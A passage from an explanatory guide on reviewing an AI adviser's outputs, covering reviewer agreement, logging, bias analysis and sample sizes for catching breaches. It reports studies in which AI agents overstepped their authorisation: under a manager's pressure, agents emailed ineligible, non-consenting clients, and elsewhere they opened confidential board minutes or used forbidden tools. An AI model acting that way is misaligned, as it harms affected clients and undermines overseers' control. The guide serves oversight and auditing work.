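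Here pₒ is the share of outputs on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance if each kept their own overall pass rate but gave verdicts without regard to content. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it only matches chance.

Suppose two reviewers at the company score 100 replies. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and each fails 5 more that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the replies, but because each passes 90 and fails 10, chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Of the 15 replies that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only 5.

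*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement. This threshold is a convention, and a company might reasonably want a higher one for a criterion that decides who gets an interview.

The company should add suspected failures and borderline cases to the test set, because a random sample may contain very few departures from its principles. If 2% of its outputs depart from them, a random 100 will contain about two departures. A reviewer who passed everything unread would agree with a perfect reviewer on about 98 of the 100, but kappa would be zero. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three models agreed with people on 24 of 30 records of AI agents at work. Kappa was only 0.14, because people had found five violations and the committee found one of those. Once the company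 adds the harder cases, kappa will measure agreement on that mixture, so two kappas should be compared only when the mixtures are similar.

Calculating kappa separately for each criterion also helps. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two rounds of scoring on 50 items. Naturalness had the highest kappa, 0.870, even though it might seem a matter of taste, and response length had the lowest, 0.506. Factual accuracy reached 0.622, and the disagreements were typically about whether an omission counted as a factual gap. The company's reviewers could easily disagree in the same way about a reply that leaves out the €10 payment.

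When kappa is low, the reviewers should read the outputs they disagreed on. If eight of the ten disputed replies only linked to the compensation page, one ruling on such replies would settle most of the disagreements. The reviewers should then score a fresh set, because they will remember the old one. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't prove that they are right, since two people who misunderstand refund law in the same way will agree perfectly.

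### What published attempts have achieved

Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used language models to turn four policy documents into 427 distinct rules with fields for scope, conditions, exceptions and severity. A language model classed 58.8% of the rules as testable. The share was 75.0% for Microsoft's standard on responsible AI but 33.3% for the part of the EU AI Act they used. These percentages are rough, because the model's accuracy against human labels ranged from 55% to 76% depending on the document. A reviewer could test only 50 of the 427 rules by examining a system's inputs and outputs.

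The clearest evidence for writing the standard down case by case comes from Liu and colleagues. They had one model judge 200 chatbot replies that people had already labelled, first with the full set of policies and then with the handling contract for each case. Agreement with the human labels rose from 56.5% to 80.5%, and the number of faulty replies the model missed fell from 85 to 35, out of 115. Only the written standard differed between the two runs, so it probably caused the improvement. Still, missing 35 faulty replies is a poor result for a company that wants to rely on the verdicts.

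Results elsewhere vary widely. Zhang and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 the whole OpenAI document and asked whether replies complied with it. Pairs of models agreed 68% to 77% of the time, and a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.42. In one case, the models disagreed about a reply that explained a simplified way of assessing loan applications. One model passed it as educational, while another failed it because it had no warning about financial advice. A ruling on this borderline case could settle whether such explanations need a warning in every later case.

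In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), by contrast, people and a model scored each of about 20 requirements separately and reached a kappa of 0.86. Separate scoring may have helped, but Zhang and colleagues had also chosen scenarios that forced difficult trade-offs. Yes/no questions don't guarantee agreement either, since small models using a compliance checklist matched the reference answers only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time in Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*

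### What a checklist can miss

Suppose flowers for a funeral arrive a week late, and the adviser drafts a reply that offers €10 and explains how to take the complaint further. The reply passes both questions, but most people would still think it treats the customer badly. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that adding rules can't fully solve this problem, because someone must still judge which features of a case matter and which principle should prevail. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, and every reply passed. Some replies suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself, while others offered no alternative.

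This is a good reason not to rely on the checklist alone, but it doesn't justify going back to "fairly" as the only standard. The company can have someone judge a small sample of replies by the principle alone and write down why any reply seems unfair. The owner of the criterion then makes a ruling or adds a question to the checklist, such as whether the reply offers a full refund when an order is too late to serve its purpose. Razeghi likewise wants people to record their reasons, as a judge does, so that others can examine them.

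People notice new problems when they read real outputs. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), reviewers refined their criteria and added new ones after seeing what the models had written. The study leaves open whether they had discovered a better standard or were reacting to those particular examples, so the owner should approve a new criterion before anyone scores with it. A longer list of criteria also does not prove that customers fare better. The FCA says that a new tool or checklist does not by itself show an improvement.

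### When the company changes the standard

A company will sometimes change its principles on purpose. Suppose that from 1 April every complaint reply must explain how to take the complaint further, which version 1 did not require. In March, 20 of 1,000 sampled replies failed, and in April 60 of 1,000 did. The two figures are based on different standards, so the rise does not by itself show that the replies got worse.

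The company can separate the two effects by scoring both samples under both versions. If 58 of the March replies fail under version 2, and only 21 of the April replies fail under version 1, the adviser has barely changed and almost all of the increase comes from the new requirement. This works only if the company has kept the old replies and recorded a version number with every verdict.

When a company deliberately changes a principle, it needs a new baseline. It revises the adviser's instructions and the agreed answers to its reference cases (the fixed test set it runs at intervals), then measures the adviser again. It should replace the baseline only for the criteria it has changed, because resetting everything could hide a slow decline in another part of the advice. The company should do the same when the law changes, even if its own principles stay the same.

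Reviewers can also change the standard without anyone deciding to. *Who Validates the Validators?* uses the term "criteria drift" for the way people revise their idea of a good output as they grade. The company can test for it by mixing some March replies, unmarked, into the reviewers' work in June. If reviewers now fail replies that they passed in March under the same version, their standard has changed. The adviser can't be the cause, because the replies are identical.

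## What has to be recorded and examined besides the final answer?

The company can mix replies from March into its June review only if it has kept them. If it has kept only the replies, a reviewer may see that one broke a principle but not why, and some breaches can't be detected from the reply at all.

Suppose the adviser drafts a reply to a complaint about a late order and leaves out the €10 compensation. The employee may have forgotten to say how late the order was. A colleague may have edited the adviser's instructions, or the provider may have changed the model. The adviser may have read last year's compensation page, or looked for the current one and received an error message. The customer gets the same faulty letter in every case, but each cause needs a different fix.

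### What a usable record holds

Seven items would let the company tell these causes apart and follow the advice through to its effect.

| Item | What the company keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What the employee typed and attached | Did the adviser have the facts, and did the approval cover this kind of question? |
| Instructions and model version | The standing instructions in force, the model name requested and the name the provider reported | Did anyone change the system before this output? |
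| Documents consulted | Each file or passage the adviser retrieved, with its version | Did the adviser rely on a wrong or outdated source? |
| Steps taken | Every search and tool request, with the response, in order | Did the adviser look at or do anything outside its permission? |
| Output | The full draft, score or opinion | Does it break a law or a declared principle? |
| The person's response | Whether someone accepted, changed or rejected the output, and what the company finally sent or decided | Did anyone weigh the advice? |
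| Later result | An appeal, a refund, a contract dispute, a new employee's progress | Did the advice turn out to be sound? |

Along with what the employee types, the model receives standing instructions, passages from company files and often earlier messages, all added by the system. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes software for auditing AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as search or email. Before each call to the model, the software saves the complete text being sent, so a researcher can read what the agent received instead of guessing from its answer. It also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported. If the names differ, the company can ask its provider why, though a match does not rule out an unannounced update.

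The log of steps has to include what the tools returned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates observations, such as a tool's response, from a model's interpretation of them. If the adviser searches for a supplier's contract, gets an error and then writes that no contract exists, the error is the observation and the adviser's statement is an interpretation. A log that kept only the statement would mislead the reviewer as well as the manager.

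Recording why the adviser did something is harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) took one example log for each of six widely used agent tools and checked how much of a decision an investigator could reconstruct from it. The logs fully supplied between 42.9% and 85.7% of the required items, and the reasoning trace was a gap in all six. Solozobov worked alone with a self-built tool and demonstration logs, so the percentages may not hold for a real company's logs.

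*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a rationale that a model makes up later from a record. If a reviewer asks the adviser to explain itself afterwards, the company should therefore store the explanation as one more output and rely on the searches and documents to find out what happened.

To record how a person responded to the AI's advice, the company needs to keep both the draft and the letter it sent, because "accepted with changes" could mean a corrected comma or a reversed decision. In hiring, it should also log whether the recruiter opened the application before rejecting it. The ICO found that managers at some employers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. The log would show whether the company has the same problem, but not whether recruiters read the applications they opened.

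The company sees later job performance only for the people it hired, and better logging can't change that. If the adviser wrongly scores good applicants below 70, nothing that happens later will reveal the mistake. The company could check for such mistakes by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off.

These items are usually recorded in different places, with the request in the adviser's log, the letter in the email system and the refund in the accounts. NIST lists fragmented logging among the barriers to monitoring. Giving each output a number and recording it in all three systems would solve much of this.

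The company must also be able to trust the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Each entry also carries a short code computed from the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. These measures protect against an employee who wants to hide a change to the instructions, and against an attacker who takes over an agent and tries to erase the evidence.

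### Bias that no single output shows

FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokerage firms, suggests storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and checking regularly for errors or bias. A reviewer can find many errors by reading one output, but usually can't detect bias against a group that way. A rejected applicant nearly always has some weakness that would justify the rejection, but the adviser may be treating that weakness more harshly in women than in men. A reviewer who sees only one application can't tell, because she has nothing to compare it with.

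Suppose the invented company's adviser assesses 1,000 applicants in a month.

| Applicants | Assessed | Recommended for interview | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 240 | 40.0% |
| Women | 400 | 110 | 27.5% |

If the adviser had recommended women at the same rate as men, it would have recommended 160 women, 50 more than it did. Nobody could pick out those 50 by reading the rejections, since every rejection might look reasonable.

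The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias. Suppose the applicants wanted two kinds of job. For warehouse jobs, the adviser recommended half of the men (200 of 400) and half of the women (50 of 100). For office jobs, it recommended a fifth of the men (40 of 200) and a fifth of the women (60 of 300). The overall gap then arose because most of the women applied for the office jobs, which were harder to get. Equal overall rates can also hide a large gap in one kind of job. The company therefore has to record which job each person applied for and compare the rates for men and women within each kind of job. With few applicants, it also needs a statistical test, because chance alone can produce a gap.

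If a gap remains, the company can take saved applications, change only the name or another sign of gender, and run each version several times. A consistent difference in the scores would be strong evidence that the adviser itself treats men and women differently. The company can do this only if it has saved the full request, including the instructions and documents.

The review should also compare the rates for each group after people have acted on the advice. If the adviser recommends 40% of both men and women but managers turn down more of the recommended women, the fault lies with the managers. The same method works for complaints. If customers with foreign names receive an average goodwill payment of €15 and others with the same problem receive €25, the difference looks unfair, even though no single payment of €15 would.

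All these comparisons need facts the adviser should not be given. The company can ask applicants for their sex and ethnic origin on a separate form and link the form to the assessment by number. Ethnic origin is special category data in Europe, so the company needs a legal ground for collecting it and should let very few people see it.

### A breach that reading the emails would miss

Rates show patterns in what an adviser recommends, but not how it reached a recommendation or an action, and sometimes the breach occurs in that process.

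Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and a compliance consultant who came in two days a month. An AI agent had to email quarterly performance updates only to existing clients whom the firm had classed as professional investors and who had consented to direct marketing. Using personal data for direct marketing without consent is a criminal offence in Hong Kong. The database held 415 synthetic contact records, with deliberate gaps and contradictions like those in small firms' records. In the version used for the main results, 14 people met all three conditions. The agent could search contacts, look up portfolios, read documents and send emails, though the simulation did not deliver the emails.

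The main comparison was between two sets of standing instructions. One listed the three conditions, while the other described the agent's job only as helping the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then complained, up to six times, that the updates had reached too few people. The manager never named an ineligible group or lifted a condition, and the most forceful request was for "a serious number by end of day". When the agent asked whom to include, the manager told it to use its judgement.

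| Version of the test | Runs that widened the search | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated, no pressure | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Purpose stated, three messages | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Purpose stated, six messages | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Purpose unstated, six messages | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Purpose unstated, six messages, with four controls | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

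The table leaves out recipients whose eligibility the firm couldn't have proved because their duplicate records contradicted each other. Even without pressure, there were one to five of them per run. Voroshilov attributes these cases to the data, not the agent.

Two figures in Voroshilov's abstract differ from the detailed results. The abstract says that agents with a stated purpose refused six successive requests and breached in two of fifteen runs, but the detailed results give two of fifteen for three messages and four of fifteen for six. The abstract also says that 94% of the 220 recipients in the largest run had not demonstrably consented. The breakdown shows that 131 of them, about 60%, lacked consent, while 94% fell outside the authorised audience for any reason. Neither correction changes the main result. Under the same pressure, stating the purpose cut the number of breaching runs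 from thirteen to four, but the agents still widened their searches in every run.

Each of the 220 emails had a correctly calculated return, a correct comparison with the benchmark and a suitable closing. A compliance officer could have read them all and found nothing to correct, because the fault was in who received them. The officer would have needed the client database to see that a recipient had never consented.

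Voroshilov concludes that reviewing outputs cannot detect this kind of harm. That is true if reviewers only read the text, but a firm that compared the recipients with its client records would have caught the unlawful emails. This comparison would still have missed the eleven runs in which an agent with a stated purpose and six messages searched beyond the authorised audience but emailed nobody ineligible. Only the search log shows these near misses, and a firm that sees them can act before an impatient manager gets a worse result.

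The log must also contain what each search returned, as an early mistake in the simulation shows. In pilot runs, the search tool ignored misspelt field names, so a search that appeared to filter the contacts returned all 415. A log of requests alone would have made the agent look careful. Voroshilov discarded 51 pilot runs because of this and similar faults.

The four controls showed the agent the purpose at every turn, limited its searches to eligible contacts, logged its actions alongside what it was authorised to do, and checked each email before it was sent. The log did not stop any actions. When Voroshilov removed the search limit, agents widened their searches in 11 of 15 runs but emailed nobody ineligible. With only the log and the final check, they widened their searches in all 15 runs and tried to email ineligible people 2 to 12 times per run. The check blocked every attempt, but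 in two of those runs the agents did not reach any eligible recipients either.

Which condition the agents ignored depended on the firm's records. With the main database, they ignored investor classification and kept to consent. In another version, ignoring classification would have added only 11 people and ignoring consent 132, and the agents ignored consent in all 15 runs. Voroshilov argues that agents drop whichever condition would add the most people if ignored. That doesn't fully fit, because ignoring consent would have added more people in the main database too. Still, a firm can't assume from another firm's test that its own agent would keep to the same rule.

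Voroshilov presents the study as proof that this failure can happen, and it can't support much more. Voroshilov, the only author, designed the controls, scored the breaches without a second assessor and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. Nearly all the runs used one model, deepseek-chat. GPT-4o also widened its search in two runs, and in one of them it emailed 28 ineligible people, but a step limit cut both runs short. The data and the manager's messages are synthetic, and Voroshilov did not test the controls on a second model.

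### Where in a task agents exceed their permission

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, looked for the same kind of overreach in 648 simulated tasks in which no manager applied pressure. The agent could finish each task using only permitted steps, but a permitted step returned a detail that made an unauthorised step look useful.

They distinguished four ways of overstepping. In the complaints department, an adviser answering a customer about a late parcel might open the driver's personnel file (data), use the payment system when it may only draft (tool), write to the courier demanding compensation (scope), or keep checking the customer's account after the case has closed (time).

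Reading too much was the most common kind of overreach for nearly all of the 13 models. It tended to happen early, between about 20% and 50% of the way from the first tool call to the last action. Doing more than the user asked and carrying on too long clustered at 60% to 80%, and unauthorised use of tools peaked after 70%. A log that starts when the adviser begins to write its answer would therefore miss most of the unauthorised reading. The log may be the only evidence that an agent opened a file for no good reason, whereas an email also leaves a copy with its recipient.

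In one pair of runs, a user asked for a summary of a third-quarter financial report for the marketing team. One agent read the report, emailed the summary and stopped. The other came across a reference to a board meeting, opened the confidential minutes and added the fourth-quarter budget plans to its summary. Both did what the user had asked. A reviewer who read only the summaries might prefer the second one because it contains more information.

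The six models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, did so in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3%, but it completed just 27% of the tasks, so its low rate is weak evidence of restraint. The tasks rarely forced the agents to overstep, since 86% of those analysed had at least one run that completed the task without overstepping. The rates changed little when Cao and colleagues repeated the tests, which suggests that a company could identify its adviser's habits by examining a modest number of complete logs.

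Cao and colleagues put a temptation to overstep in every task, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary offices. The timing may partly reflect where the designers placed the temptations. When a person checked 20 of the tasks, 12 passed all five quality tests, and in 6 the permitted route had a flaw. The scoring counted only the unauthorised steps the designers had listed in advance, so it may have missed others.

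### What a full record costs

Storage is the smallest cost for a company that deals mainly in text. If each of the 20,000 monthly outputs came with 150 kilobytes of requests, passages and steps, the company would add 3 gigabytes a month. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the most expensive records to keep and search at scale are those that link a piece of information to the action it led to.

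The documents themselves are harder to record, because they may be large or confidential and people keep changing them. Copying every résumé into the log would create a second store of applicants' health details and home addresses for the company to protect. The company could instead log each file's version number and a code that changes whenever the file does, as long as it keeps the old versions in their usual place. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says a record should distinguish material that a policy withheld from material the system never captured. Otherwise a reviewer who finds a blank can't tell whether to ask for access or report a fault.

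A log of who asked the AI adviser what also reveals information about the staff. It may show that a recruiter asked three times how to word a rejection, or that a contract manager asked about her own overtime. *Managing AI Risk In The Workplace* (2026), from the UK law firm Lewis Silkin, describes a case study in which prompts typed into the employer's own AI tool were the first sign that an employee was setting up a competing business. An employer may have good reason to investigate that, but if people expect managers to read everything they type, some will ask the adviser less or take their questions elsewhere.

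European data protection authorities dealt with this problem before offices used language models. According to *WP29 releases extensive employee privacy guidance*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, employees need a clear and accessible policy on how their employer monitors them. The IAPP also asks whether employers are using systems designed to detect technical anomalies to judge people's performance. The invented company logs override rates to find out whether its recruiters weigh the advice, but a year later someone could easily put each recruiter's rate into her appraisal. Recruiters would then have a reason to reject a few recommendations at random.

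The company can reduce the risk by stating in writing what the logs are for, replacing names with codes, and looking at team figures before anyone asks for an individual's. Codes give limited protection, because research cited by NIST shows that timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even without a name. If the Lyon office has only one recruiter, a log that shows the office and role identifies that person.

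Opponents in a lawsuit may also ask for the logs. National Law Review's *Every Prompt Leaves a Record* explains that American courts can treat AI chats much like email, and that companies may have to preserve them once they reasonably anticipate litigation. Lewis Silkin warns that in the UK routine deletion must stop as soon as litigation is "in contemplation", and that AI logs are easy to overlook because they may be deleted automatically or sit on the supplier's servers. A company that recorded less to reduce this risk would also have no evidence when its conduct was proper. Voroshilov makes this point about the simulated firm, which could have shown a regulator its sent emails but not the occasions when its agent refused to go further.

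It is better to set a retention period for each kind of record, delete on schedule, and suspend deletion when a dispute is likely. Hiring records should be kept longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. Full copies of personal documents can often be deleted sooner than the scores and decisions.

### Advice that never enters the record

Even a complete log covers only the systems the company controls. KVIA's *Nearly 2 in 5 US workers have put company information into personal AI accounts* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 500 employed American adults. Of these, 38% had put work information into a personal AI account their employer did not control, including 11.4% who had entered contracts or legal documents and 10.6% who had entered employee information. A law firm that handles business disputes commissioned the survey, and 500 answers to an online poll give only a rough estimate.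 Even a much lower share would matter to the invented company, because if a manager pastes two résumés into her own chatbot, asks which is better and records the choice as hers, the log shows a purely human decision.

Personal accounts can also expose confidential material. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's chats with the consumer version of Claude were not privileged, even though some contained information from his lawyers. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* notes that the ruling left open how a court would treat a closed company system. A contract manager who wants advice on a dispute is probably safer using the company's AI adviser than her own account, but she should still ask the company's lawyers first.

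Banning every other tool may make the gap larger. In March 2026 the Turkish data protection authority published guidance on generative AI at work. According to Mondaq's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, the authority considers a blanket ban impractical and warns that it may encourage staff to use such tools out of the employer's sight. The company will probably learn more if it gives people an approved adviser that is good enough to use, asks about other AI tools on its decision forms, and runs an occasional anonymous survey. If a third of recruiters say they use their own chatbots, the interview rates in the company's table still describe its adviser but not all the AI advice behind its hiring.

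## How often should outputs be reviewed, and how many?

No general standard sets how often a company must review an AI adviser's outputs. In their NIST survey, Rao and colleagues list as open questions how often to review and whether the calendar or particular events should determine the timing. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The invented company therefore has to choose its own schedule, and reviewing every output would be impractical. If one review takes six minutes (another invented figure), reviewing all 20,000 outputs would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about thirteen full-time employees.

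### Intervals that regulators and standards name

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, does not set a review frequency. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition, requires an organisation to carry out risk assessments, impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews at "planned intervals", and to repeat the risk assessment when someone proposes or makes a significant change. The organisation decides when to measure the system and analyse the results. When planning audits, it must consider how important each process is and what earlier audits found. The invented company could therefore audit its hiring assessments every quarter and its contract opinions once a year, then audit the contract opinions more often if the first audit went badly.

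The ICO says in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) that it expects British employers to test regularly for biased outputs, and it lists "considering monthly bias reviews" as good practice. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* presents monthly reviews as something many employers reported doing, not as a duty. Dechert's summary suggests that the ICO expects monthly reviews, which is stronger than the ICO's own wording.

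Failing to review past outputs can count against an employer. The ICO describes an employer whose chat-based tool marked candidates green, amber or red. The ICO saw no evidence that the employer periodically checked the tool's decisions for accuracy or bias, or tracked how often a reviewer offered a job to someone marked red. It concluded that the employer was probably processing candidates' information unfairly.

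New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. An independent auditor must compare selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. However, the law requires no specific action on the result, and DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller has also called enforcement of the law "ineffective".

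An AI adviser can change between annual audits. If the auditor finishes on 1 February and the provider replaces the model on 1 March, the employer can rely on the old audit for another eleven months. A company that wants to know how its adviser currently behaves needs more frequent reviews.

### Combining several kinds of review

A company can combine reviews that run at different speeds. The schedule below is one that the invented company might adopt.

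| Review | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | On every output | Software flags any reply about a very late order that doesn't mention the €10 payment |
| Approval by a person | Before a high-stakes action | A recruiter reads each application that the adviser recommends rejecting |
| Random sample | Every week | Reviewers score 200 outputs against the written criteria |
| Analysis by group | Every month | An analyst compares interview rates for men and women within each kind of job |
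| Full review | Once or twice a year | Managers re-examine the criteria, the reference cases, the adviser's permissions and the tasks it does |
| Triggered review | After a model update, a new law, a complaint or an incident | Staff rerun the reference cases and read recent outputs of the affected kind |

Automatic checks cost little per output, but they find only what somebody thought to look for. A program that checks whether a letter mentions €10 won't detect that the letter would strike a grieving customer as callous. The company needs the random sample to find problems that nobody predicted. Participants in NIST's workshops worried about the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data is easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be.

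Approval is the only type of review in the table in which a person checks the advice before it can cause harm. Approving every output would cost too much, so the company has to sort outputs by risk. *DelistBench* (2026), a test of models that fill gaps in a database of corporate events, suggests one way to do this. Software clears the low-risk records, medium-risk records get further automatic checks, and a person reviews the high-risk records that remain unresolved. People had to review at least 27.3% of records in the test set, but its designers had deliberately made difficult cases common. The share in real use would depend on how often such cases occur, so a company has to measure it on its own outputs. *DelistBench* also warns against achieving a low review rate by overlooking the cases that matter. A company can guard against this by including some cleared outputs in its random sample.

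Triggered reviews need rules that staff have agreed in advance, or a busy manager will decide that an update doesn't count. When the provider announces a new model, the company can run its reference cases before anyone uses the model and then double the weekly sample for a month. When the law changes, the company has to revise its review criteria before anyone reviews against them. If a customer complains that the adviser wrongly denied her a refund, the reviewer should read other refusals from the same weeks as well as hers. ISO/IEC 42001 likewise requires an organisation to determine whether similar failures exist when it finds one.

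Scheduled reviews are still needed alongside those triggered by events, because the company won't always hear about a model update and can't rely on complaints to reveal problems. According to research that Rao and colleagues collected, people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or if they don't know that they can. An applicant the company rejects for an unlawful reason usually sees only a polite letter that doesn't mention it.

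### How many outputs must someone read to find a breach?

Suppose each output has the same chance, p, of being a breach. The chance that one output is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that all n outputs in a random sample are sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance that the sample contains at least one breach, the chance that it contains none must be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives:

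n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The answer has to be rounded up to a whole output.

| Share of outputs that are breaches | Outputs to review | Time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 hours |

Departures from the company's principles, at 2% of outputs, are easy to find. A weekly sample of 200 would contain four on average, and only about one such sample in fifty would contain none. Serious breaches, at 0.1%, are much harder to find. The formula slightly overestimates the number of reviews needed here, because the reviewers draw from a fixed pile of 20,000 outputs containing 20 serious breaches and never draw the same output twice. About 2,800 reviews would give a good chance of finding one, but would still take 280 hours.

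The calculation works only if the sample is random. If reviewers read every output from Monday morning and no others, they will miss a bad edit that someone makes on Tuesday and reverses on Friday. A program should pick outputs at random from the whole week.

The same equation shows what a company can conclude from a sample with no breaches. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. The equation then becomes:

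p ≈ 3 / n

If a random sample of n outputs contains no breach, the company can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because, at any higher rate, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one breach.

If the invented company's 500 approval tests found no serious breaches, the rule of three would show only that the rate of serious breaches was probably below 0.6%. In a month of 20,000 outputs, 0.6% is 120 serious breaches, six times the true number. To show that the rate was probably no higher than 0.1%, the company would have needed about 3,000 cases without a serious breach. The rule applies only when the sample contains no breaches; a single breach raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases.

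Showing that a failure rate is below a set limit takes far fewer reviews than measuring the rate precisely. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which studies models that stand in for laboratory experiments, estimates that certifying a failure rate of at most 1%, with a 5% risk of error, takes about 300 audit rounds. This nearly matches the 299 in the table. The paper's experiment used 15,000 rounds because the researchers wanted to estimate failure rates to three decimal places.

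*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems that help doctors with diagnosis, suggests reviewing about 1,000 cases when serious harm occurs in about 1% of them, so that auditors can expect to see ten. It treats this as a minimum for detecting harm. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, because a count of ten is compatible with a true average anywhere from about five to eighteen. At the invented company, where serious breaches are ten times rarer, reviewers would have to read 10,000 outputs, half the adviser's monthly total, to expect to see ten.

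This makes it hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the problem for models that developers have trained further to make a failure rarer. With a small sample, the researchers could set only an upper limit on the failure rate before and after training, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. Suppose the company rewrites the adviser's instructions to prevent unlawful rejections, and the next weekly sample contains none. A weekly sample of 200 would contain no serious breach about four times in five even if the new instructions had done nothing. The company could judge the remedy better by writing a few hundred test applications like the one that went wrong.

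### Reviewing more of the high-stakes outputs

Suppose the company can review 800 outputs a month, which takes 80 hours. If it picks them at random from all 20,000 outputs, each of the 20 serious breaches has a 4% chance of selection. The chance of missing all 20 is about 0.96 to the power of 20, or 44%, so the sample has about a 56% chance of including at least one.

The company is much more likely to review a serious breach if it knows roughly where such breaches occur. Suppose it marks 1,000 outputs a month as high-stakes. About 650 are recommendations to reject an applicant, and the rest are replies to complaints about injuries and opinions on ending a contract. If 15 of the 20 serious breaches are among these 1,000 outputs and reviewers read 200 of the 1,000 at random, each of the 15 has a 20% chance of being selected, and the probability that the sample includes at least one is about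 97%. This uses a quarter of the company's 800 reviews and leaves 600 for the other 19,000 outputs.

The managers who choose the high-stakes outputs are guessing, but a wrong guess does little harm here. If serious breaches are spread evenly, only one of the 20 will be among the high-stakes outputs. Reviewing 200 high-stakes outputs and 600 others then gives about a 57% chance of including at least one serious breach, roughly the same as before. Even if the high-stakes outputs contain no serious breaches, the chance falls only to 47%.

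These are the chances that a reviewer reads a serious breach, but the reviewer may not recognise it. If reviewers recognised half of the serious breaches they read, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 56% to about 33% in the purely random sample, and from 97% to about 79% in the 200 high-stakes reviews.

A sample that favours risky outputs makes the adviser look worse than it is, so the company has to correct for this when it estimates the overall rate. Suppose reviewers find three serious breaches among the 200 high-stakes outputs, which are one in five of the month's high-stakes outputs, and none among the 600 others. The company should then estimate about 15 serious breaches for the month. The 600 others add none to the estimate, though there may still be a few among the outputs nobody reviewed. Without the correction, dividing three by 800 and applying that rate to the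 whole month would give an estimate of 75.

Sampling each group of outputs in proportion to its size is usually the better way to measure an overall rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of exam questions, of which the model had got 80.54% right. The researchers grouped the answers by the model's confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 human-checked answers. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each group, and 2.46 when they sampled in proportion to group size. Equal numbers did worse because many of the checks went to small groups that hardly affected the total.

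The company therefore has two competing aims. Catching serious breaches favours reviewing high-stakes outputs, while finding out whether the adviser is getting worse overall favours a representative sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) deals with the same problem in laboratories, where auditors with a limited budget check whether researchers still understand work that AI has done for them. Auditors may choose work that is important or that a person seems not to have reviewed, but the proposal keeps some audits random, or spread across teams, so that trends remain meaningful. The invented company's 600 ordinary reviews serve that purpose, as long as it keeps the split between high-stakes and ordinary reviews the same each month or corrects for any change.

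Some companies will also use a judge model to score outputs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where the model's scores predict people's scores well and more where they don't. This reduces human review most when the model is much more reliable on some criteria than on others. At the invented company, a judge model might usually agree with people about whether a letter mentions the €10 but often disagree about whether its tone is fair, so reviewers could spend most of their time on tone. They would still have to check some letters for the payment, in case the judge model changed.

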